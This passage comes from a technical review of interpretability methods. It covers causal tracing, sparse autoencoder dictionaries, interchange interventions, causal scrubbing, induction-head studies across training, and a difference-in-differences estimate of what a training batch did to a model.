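Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work, though if an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

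These figures need careful interpretation because nearly all the edits worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and the last layer's failures probably account for much of the 94.7%. The high scores also weaken the original reasoning, because if editing works in almost every layer, a successful edit in one layer is little evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the two measures were related, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success much better.

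Dormant directions offer a possible explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that in GPT-2 XL, changing the activations along a single direction can often approximate a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore create a new route to the false answer without changing the stored fact.

The best place to change an answer can differ from the place where the answer normally comes from, so causal tracing can be right about where the information passes even when an edit works better elsewhere. To find out whether a successful edit supports a claim about storage, the researcher has to make the same edit in layers where tracing shows no effect. If the edit works equally well there, its success is not evidence of where the fact is stored.

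### Features that depend on the dictionary

Interventions on features add another uncertainty because the researcher's tools partly determine what counts as a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector accurately while using only a few directions from a learned dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size in advance. If features are the studied network's real building blocks, dictionaries of different sizes should eventually settle on the same ones.

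Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that made the rebuilt activations more accurate supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made them less accurate mostly duplicated what was already there. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve accuracy. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) had no close match among the 768 in a smaller one. Lin and Liu put the missing share at about a third. One missing feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably less accurate on text where that feature was active.

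A larger dictionary fills gaps, but it can also merge concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square". A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it can describe the blue square with a single feature, which makes the penalty smaller.

Leask and colleagues tested for such mergers by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model matched sets of parts to the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they may not fully describe many of the features.

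Dictionary size affects what an intervention measures. With the small dictionary, a researcher can suppress "blue" and leave the shape alone. With the larger one, suppressing "blue square" removes both, and any change in the output could come from either. Failing to find a feature for a concept is also weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, since a different dictionary might contain one. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but they doubt that larger dictionaries will produce a definitive list of features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

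The results of Patrawala and colleagues raise a related doubt about dictionaries trained on a single layer. The next layer may cancel some of the features in that layer, and the dictionary cannot separate these from features that persist.

A researcher can test how much a result depends on the dictionary by repeating the intervention with dictionaries of several sizes. If suppressing one dictionary's feature for Texas changes the model's answer, but suppressing the nearest equivalent in another dictionary does not, the first result is not yet evidence about how the network represents Texas.

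## Can interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

Researchers who know which components matter for a behaviour may still not know what those components compute. A network that adds three numbers could add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both algorithms give the same answer, so testing the network on ordinary sums can't show which one it runs. But they compute different partial sums, and a researcher can try to find the partial sum in the network and change it.

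Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network should lead to the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that this framework also covers patching, ablation and steering.

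### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers using three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Their hypothesis is that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, L1 holds the third number, and the output adds L3 and L1. They test the claim about L3 as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The partial sum is 4 and the answer is 9.
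2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. The partial sum is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace the partial sum of 4 with the 9 from step 2. The answer is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network by saving L3's value on [4, 5, 6] and inserting it into a run on [1, 3, 5]. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 14.

This is an interchange intervention, which is ordinary activation patching except that the algorithm predicts exactly what the output should be. The input the network is processing, [1, 3, 5], is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source.

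If L3 held something else, the output would usually differ from 14. It would be 9 if L3 had no effect, and 11 if L3 held only the second number. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because L3 could hold either the first number (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 11). Working out what a neuron holds therefore takes several pairs of inputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose that L3 really holds only the first number, and that the rest of the network adds the other two. Four pairs might then give these results:

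| Base | Source | Predicted output | Network's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 12 | No |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 10 | 12 | No |
| [1, 3, 5] | [2, 3, 9] | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| [2, 3, 9] | [1, 3, 5] | 13 | 13 | Yes |

The accuracy is 50%, even though the network adds perfectly when nobody intervenes. Both matches occur because the base and the source have the same second number. If every pair had this property, the false hypothesis would score 100%, so the score depends heavily on which pairs the researcher tests.

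Full causal abstraction is stricter because it requires both the outputs and the intermediate variables to agree after every intervention. Researchers usually compare only outputs, since comparing intermediate variables requires knowing how to translate activations into the algorithm's values. In an Alignment Forum post, Erik Jenner and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can therefore score 100% while including steps the network doesn't perform, as long as these don't affect the output. They also recommend swapping several variables at once, because redundant components can make the results of single swaps misleading, as they can with single ablations.

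### Variables spread over several neurons

In the addition example, each variable has its own neuron, but a network can also spread a variable over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a minimal example. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

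h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) passes, with 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ holds the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, so the network should answer yes. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers no. The hidden layer keeps the two inputs separate, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees from h₁ and h₂. If the researcher rotates the activations back, replaces the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

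Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. A program then runs many interchange interventions, adjusting the rotation after each batch so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions more often. The network's weights stay fixed. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

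Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. It outputs yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results reached 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A search limited to groups of whole neurons reached only 60% for the same algorithm. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves everything else to the final step, scored about 50%. The method could therefore distinguish these two algorithms, although the scores come from the same data that the program used to find the rotation.

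A perfect score can still give the wrong idea of what a variable represents. The same researchers studied BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But within those coordinates, they found a part that behaved like the identity of a single word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. They concluded that the network had stored the two words, not the relation between them. Similarly, L3 in the addition network could hold the first two numbers separately instead of their sum, and swapping all of L3 would give the same results either way. In the network that compares pairs, a similar search within the variable for the first pair scored only about 51%, which suggests that the network had computed whether the objects matched.

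### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, takes the opposite approach. It makes only changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, then checks that the output stays the same. To test the hypothesis about the addition network on [1, 3, 5], a researcher would make three replacements:

- L3 takes its value from a random input whose first two numbers add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 8].
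- L1 takes its value from a random input whose third number is 5, such as [7, 0, 5].
- L2, which has no role in the hypothesis, takes its value from any input, such as [4, 5, 6].

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 9. If L3 held only the first number and L2 held the second, the output would be 2 + 5 + 5 = 12. Researchers usually average the model's prediction error over many inputs and check whether the replacements change the average, which is a more lenient test because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

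Jenner and colleagues show that causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that interchange interventions reject. One of their examples can be adapted to the addition network. Suppose that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers and L1 holds the third, but someone claims that L3 and L1 each store the total of all three and that the output is the average of the two totals. This claim gives the right answer for every ordinary input. Under it, causal scrubbing may replace the value of L3 or L1 only with its value on an input that has the same three numbers, which is the same input. Nothing changes, so the false claim passes. An interchange intervention on L3, with [4, 5, 6] as the source, gives a different result. If the claim were true, the output would be 12, the average of the source total of 15 and the original total of 9, but the network outputs 14.

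Causal scrubbing can also be a stricter test than interchange interventions. If a component affects the output both directly and through a later component, causal scrubbing can send a value from a different input along each route, while an interchange intervention sends the same value along both. The extra combinations may reveal a mistake that interchange interventions miss. They also require a lot of computation, since the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and they may push the network into states it never normally reaches.

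### Many explanations for one small network

Passing a test is strong evidence for an algorithm only if rival algorithms fail it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether rivals do fail, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They assumed the explanation would be a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, each matched to some part of the network.

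In one study, researchers first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fitted the recorded activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could play the role of each gate. They found 159 matches with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

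One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron's activation varies continuously but a gate is either on or off, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. In another of their networks, one neuron counts as on for every input except (1, 1) if the cut-off is 0.78, but only when exactly one input is 1 if the cut-off is 0.99. With the higher cut-off, the neuron computes XOR and the output can copy it, whereas with the lower one XOR has to be computed elsewhere in the network.

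The 45,500 interpretations make the problem look worse for intervention methods than it is, because they only had to fit the recorded activations. Interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs, rule out much more. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logical formulas for XOR on the network with the ambiguous neuron, and only four could be matched to it. That is a substantial reduction, but it still leaves four candidates for the algorithm the network runs.

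As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

These networks are tiny, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 sub-networks in its last few layers alone that reproduced those layers' output. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

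### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the matching function can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

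- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The addition example illustrates why this works. Suppose that a network adds the first two numbers first, and a researcher wants to match it to the algorithm that adds the last two first. Each input produces different activations, so the matching function can identify [1, 3, 5] from its activations, compute 3 + 5 = 8 and store 8 in a new coordinate. The researcher then replaces the 8 with 11, the corresponding sum from [4, 5, 6]. Under the algorithm, the output should now be 1 + 11 = 12. To convert the coordinates back, the function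 only has to map them to activations that make the network output 12, which exist by the third assumption. The output matches the prediction because the matching function has done the addition itself.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding, but acknowledge that the third can fail. The theorem shows only that a matching function exists, not that anyone can find it. When Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the matching function on the task with pairs of objects, the algorithm that stores the first object still scored only about 50%.

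Other searches found matches where they should have failed. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John to test an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They tried to match it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a flexible matching function, the accuracy was 100% for models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. The two smallest sizes could not do the task even after training.

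The most convincing experiment was a small version of a benchmark with planted mechanisms, using networks whose algorithms were known. Each network had to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute "P and Q" and "Q and R" as intermediate steps, and another to compute Q and "P or R".

| Algorithm in the network | Accuracy of the right algorithm, linear matching | Accuracy of the wrong algorithm, linear matching | Difference with flexible matching |
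|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost none |
| Q and (P or R) | About 100% | About 65% | None |

With linear matching, interventions identified the right algorithm in both networks. With flexible matching, they could hardly distinguish it from the wrong one.

### Possible remedies

Given the results in the table, an obvious remedy is to allow only linear matching functions. Some evidence from language models supports this. As the Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the task with names, the accuracy of linear matching rose roughly along with the model's own performance, while flexible matching was nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

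However, small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store some variables non-linearly. A researcher who allows only linear functions would miss such a variable and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it. Linear matching can also mislead researchers. In some of the Pythia experiments, it scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task. A simple matching function doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations by matching gates directly to neurons, without learning any function.

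Another remedy is to test the matching function on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to find the function. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on completely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model with 410 million weights. On the trained model, flexible matching still scored 100% and linear matching did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the matching function had memorised names in the untrained model but relied on something more general in the trained one.

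Generalisation is less useful for choosing between two algorithms in a trained network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the test data were also new, yet both algorithms passed when the matching was flexible. More unusual inputs might have distinguished them, but the researcher has to decide how unusual to make them. If the inputs are too unusual, the network may behave differently, and a correct account of its normal behaviour will fail the test. Requiring generalisation also limits the conclusion to the range of inputs tested.

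A researcher can also give up on finding a single algorithm. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence generally identifies a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and that researchers should say which class they have identified. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation in the class may be enough. Comparing networks may not require choosing one either, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a method for estimating whether two models share an explanation without first identifying it.

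This gives up the claim that a network runs one particular algorithm, and the explanations in a class may still imply different results for a test that nobody has tried. In the addition network, swapping L3 from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] gives 12 whether L3 holds the first number or the sum of the last two. With [1, 5, 6] as the source, the output would be 9 if L3 holds the first number and 12 if it holds the sum. Such a pair of inputs is easy to find when both hypotheses are known, but much harder to find when the rival is an algorithm that no one has thought of.

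## If an internal structure and an ability appear together in training, does one cause the other?

Swapping activations in a finished network can help show what its components compute, but not how the network learned to compute it. Checkpoints saved during training add evidence about timing. If a structure and an ability appear at the same time, the structure may have produced the ability, or a third development may have produced both.

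The best-studied case concerns induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might provide most of the in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The paper measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Other researchers usually measure few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt.

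### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, these models became better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, and the gap in log probability grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither change.

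Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, but a shared cause would produce the same pattern. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at that point in training to pass information between heads in different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could time the two changes less precisely in those models.

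Their second line of evidence came from changing the architecture. Attention heads find tokens by means of vectors called keys, and the modified models could mix each token's key with the previous token's:

new key = s × (key of this token) + (1 − s) × (key of previous token),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer do the work of an induction head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the researchers caused the shift. But the change would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token, so it does not rule out a shared cause.

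Ablation gave the strongest evidence, though only for small models. In small models with only attention heads, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had blocks of neurons, the effect was harder to interpret because heads and neurons can interact. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models, and they described as correlational the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in those models.

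### Holding activations fixed during training

Several gradual developments can combine to produce a sudden change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping activations, or holding them at chosen values throughout training. Clamping can make one part of a circuit work perfectly from the start, so the researcher can watch how the other parts develop without waiting for that part to form.

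A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why this helps. Suppose an ability depends on the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and training minimises the error

½(1 − abc)².

Training then increases a at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so progress is slow until all three have grown, and then it accelerates. Clamping b and c at 1 raises the starting rate to 0.9, and a approaches 1 with no plateau.

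Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each with a random label, followed by one of the characters again. Accuracy stalled at about 50% while the network guessed between the two labels, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. By clamping parts of the computation, they found three that had to develop together: passing information from one position to the next, matching the final character to the earlier one, and copying its label. The abrupt change came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000 when the first part was clamped. The network learned smoothly when everything except copying was clamped.

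The experiment also identified two separate causes of delay. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching part of the circuit, and using more labels slowed the copying part. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so checkpoints alone would have shown only that the heads and the ability both appeared late.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tested more directly for a third development in another minimal network, whose behaviour depended on 19 quantities. Three of these made up the induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still emerged, slightly faster than before, so no other change in that network was necessary. Both studies used artificial tasks that an induction head can solve, so they cannot show how much the heads contribute to other kinds of in-context learning.

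### Function-vector heads

The main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning in language models is function-vector heads, which represent the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as naming capital cities. They then inserted this average into the model as it processed prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

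Induction heads and function-vector heads overlapped little. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore left the top 2% of heads by function-vector score intact when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score intact when ablating function-vector heads.

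In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arose because researchers used the same name for both outcomes.

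This procedure excludes heads that do both jobs from both comparisons, so it understates the importance of induction if those heads help with few-shot tasks by copying. The answer also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of ablation and found that models that add layers during training, or reuse the same layers several times, rely more on induction heads than standard models do.

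Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. One explanation is that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism. Another is that these heads do several jobs at once, and their induction scores fall as the other jobs take up more of their attention. The timing fits both explanations, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to find out which is right.

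### What a structure does now and what it did for learning

Ablating a head after training measures how much the finished model uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this does not show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. A model may have needed a structure to learn an ability and later stopped using that structure, or it may have come to depend on a structure that it did not need to learn the ability.

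Write Y(L, N) for a model's accuracy, where L is 1 if the structure was available during training and 0 if not, and N is 1 if it is active now and 0 if not. Then

present effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

contribution to learning = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

Ablating a structure after training measures how much the trained model's ability depends on it. Preventing the structure from forming throughout training, and comparing the result with a normal model, measures the sum of that effect and the structure's contribution to learning the ability. A researcher who wants to know the contribution to learning alone needs both experiments.

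*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports a case in which a structure mattered much more for learning an ability than for using it afterwards. The structure is an extra operation that a network applies when reading from its memory. Of nine networks that had learned a recall task with this operation, seven could still do the task when it was removed, and average accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. Adding the operation to 12 networks that had finished training without it and were still guessing did not enable any of them to do the task. The operation makes learning more likely but is not necessary, since some networks learned the task without it.

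Induction heads show a milder version of the same difference. In Singh and colleagues' network, keeping only the strongest head in the second layer gave about 98% accuracy, and so did removing only that head. Any one of the eight heads could learn the task if the other seven were switched off throughout training, but it took longer. The additional heads therefore sped up learning, although the finished network hardly needed them.

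The effect of an ablation also depends on when in training it is done. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that models kept the ability to continue repeated sequences while the heads responsible for it changed. In the open model OLMoE, removing one group of early heads reduced accuracy by 10.3 percentage points when the circuit formed, but by only 4.0 at the end of training. For a group that joined later, the drop grew from 1.7 points to 4.3.

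### Training with less copying, or more

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a version of the experiment Yin and Steinhardt had suggested. They trained a billion-weight model on ordinary text, but ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. These made up 31.7% of the tokens, and ignoring errors on them removed most of the training pressure to form induction heads. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on a test of induction behaviour, compared with 12 in a standard model.

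Ignoring so many tokens might have weakened the model in general, so a control model ignored the same number, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the standard model continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences correctly, the control model 93.5%, and the copy-suppressed model 13.3%. The drop therefore came from which tokens were ignored rather than how many.

The suppressed model still developed few-shot ability. On 34 tasks that required producing an answer instead of copying it, the standard model averaged 20.6% and the suppressed model 19.5%. On prompts whose examples did not happen to include the right answer, the suppressed model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%, and the two models acquired the ability at about the same time. Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered. The measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens got worse over training in the suppressed model, which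 suggests that it mostly reflects copying.

Suppression was incomplete, so a few remaining induction heads may have helped, especially as one head was enough in the small network described above. But few-shot ability should have been delayed or absent if the abrupt formation of many induction heads were necessary. The main comparison used one run per condition, though two further pairs of runs and a larger model gave similar results.

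This considerably narrows the original claim. Induction heads are a major cause of improvements that come from repeated text, and of most in-context learning in very small models. The case that they provide most few-shot ability in larger models is much weaker. They are replaceable even for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying component copied better than standard models while forming 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

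Training that promotes induction heads gives a similar result. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) replaced some natural text with random sequences that occur twice, keeping total computation fixed. This increased induction activity, but for models with 500 million weights, the average few-shot score was 23.9 with the sequences and 23.6 without. Ablating induction heads did the most relative harm to models trained only on natural text, so much of the added activity was probably redundant.

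Induction heads can still speed up early learning. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) transplanted an induction circuit from a briefly trained donor model into one with random weights. After 30 million words of further training, the circuit alone provided about 80% of the benefit of starting from the whole donor. But that benefit was temporary. The donor's advantage over models starting from scratch in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 45% after 10 million words to 1% after 300 million.

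### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a structure that does seem to matter for learning. While training BERT, they saw some heads abruptly begin to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the first change caused the second, they added a term to the training error:

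total error = prediction error + λ × (attention between related words).

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

| Attention to related words | Prediction error | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
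| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppression lowered the grammar score, probably not only by weakening the model in general, since promotion raised the prediction error even more without affecting grammar. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the structure necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 50% on this test, and the suppressed model kept about 70% of the standard model's gain over guessing. The penalty also restricts the flow of information between related words, whether or not any head specialises in them, so it may do more than remove specialised heads.

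Briefly suppressing the structure at the start of training slightly improved prediction, perhaps because it gave the model time to learn another useful strategy. This advantage faded with longer training. Longer suppression prevented the structure from ever forming properly. An ablation at the end of training could not have revealed either effect. Comparing ordinary runs could not have revealed them either, because the strength of the structure did not predict ability across random seeds.

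### Removing a resemblance to the brain

A language model's activations can partly predict the brain activity of people reading the same text. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether language ability depends on this resemblance. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama using brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They trained a small added network to predict the scans from the activations, while training the language model to make those predictions fail. They also kept training the language model to predict words.

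The control models went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. This accounts for the side effects of fine-tuning and adversarial training. Merlin and Toneva compared the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Overall, the controls did better significantly more often. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055). With the other scans, where the procedure had removed less of the resemblance, GPT-2's results were inconsistent. Models trained to resemble the brain more closely outperformed the controls in every setting, but did not always outperform the original models.

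Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs in which resemblance fell significantly while word prediction stayed similar. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left models based on six of the eight readers. Selecting pairs by whether the treatment worked can bias the comparison, because the readers whose scans allowed a successful removal may differ from the rest.

A more serious problem is that a third factor could explain the result. Activations may predict brain activity because they contain information about grammar and meaning, which the brain also processes. Removing whatever predicts the scans would then remove some of that information, and the model would do worse on language tasks even if resemblance to the brain itself had no effect. Shuffled scans do not control for this, because they give the training procedure no consistent information to remove. The experiment also began after all the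 models had finished their original training, so the results concern what the trained models depend on, not whether resembling the brain helped them learn language.

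## What did a text do to a model that was trained only once?

In the training experiments described so far, someone had to change the training. Once a model is finished, a researcher may have only its data and checkpoints. If both are public, the researcher can use them to estimate how much training on a batch of text improved the model's predictions of that text. Lesci and colleagues did this with difference-in-differences, a design economists use to study policies that reach some groups and not others.

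### Two differences

Suppose a model trains on a batch at step g, and a researcher examines it at a later checkpoint c. The outcome for each text is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text. Write Y(c, g) for this outcome if the model trains on the text at step g, and Y(c, ∞) if it never does. The estimand is

τ(g, c) = average of Y(c, g) − Y(c, ∞) over the texts in the batch.

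The checkpoint supplies Y(c, g), but nobody can observe Y(c, ∞). Held-out text is an imperfect substitute, since it may be harder or easier to predict. Comparing the batch with itself before step g does not work either, because the model improves on all text as training continues. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Here is an example with invented log-likelihoods:

| Texts | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
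|---|---|---|---|
| Batch used at step g | −4,600 | −4,480 | +120 |
| Held-out text | −4,650 | −4,560 | +90 |

The model improved by 120 on the batch, but it also improved by 90 on text it never trained on, so the estimated effect is 30. Comparing the two groups only at checkpoint c would have given a difference of 80, but 50 of that existed before the model trained on the batch. For texts of 2,048 tokens, an effect of 30 makes each token about 1.5% more probable on average.

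If T is the average for the batch and H the average for held-out text, the estimate is

[T(c) − T(g − 1)] − [H(c) − H(g − 1)].

This equals τ(g, c) on average under two assumptions. **No anticipation** means training on the batch has no effect before step g, so T(g − 1) is also the score the batch would have had at that point if the model were never going to train on it. **Parallel trends** means that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on it as on held-out text. The missing average is therefore T(g − 1) + H(c) − H(g − 1), which is −4,600 + 90 = −4,510 in the example. Subtracting this from −4,480 gives 30.

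### How the assumptions can fail

The assumption of no anticipation is fairly safe here if the training records are right, because a network cannot react to a batch it has not reached, whereas people may change their behaviour as soon as a government announces a policy. Lesci and colleagues left out one model, with 2.8 billion weights, because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, later found very strong evidence that its developers had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one they documented. The starting score is also misleading if the model has already trained on the same text, as in a second pass through the data.

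Parallel trends is a stronger assumption. In this study, the developers had removed near-duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. The held-out text may therefore have contained more licence notices and other standard wording, which a model learns quickly. Subtracting the earlier scores removes a constant advantage but not a faster rate of improvement. If the held-out text in the example improved by 100 instead of 90 for this reason, the estimate would fall from 30 to 20.

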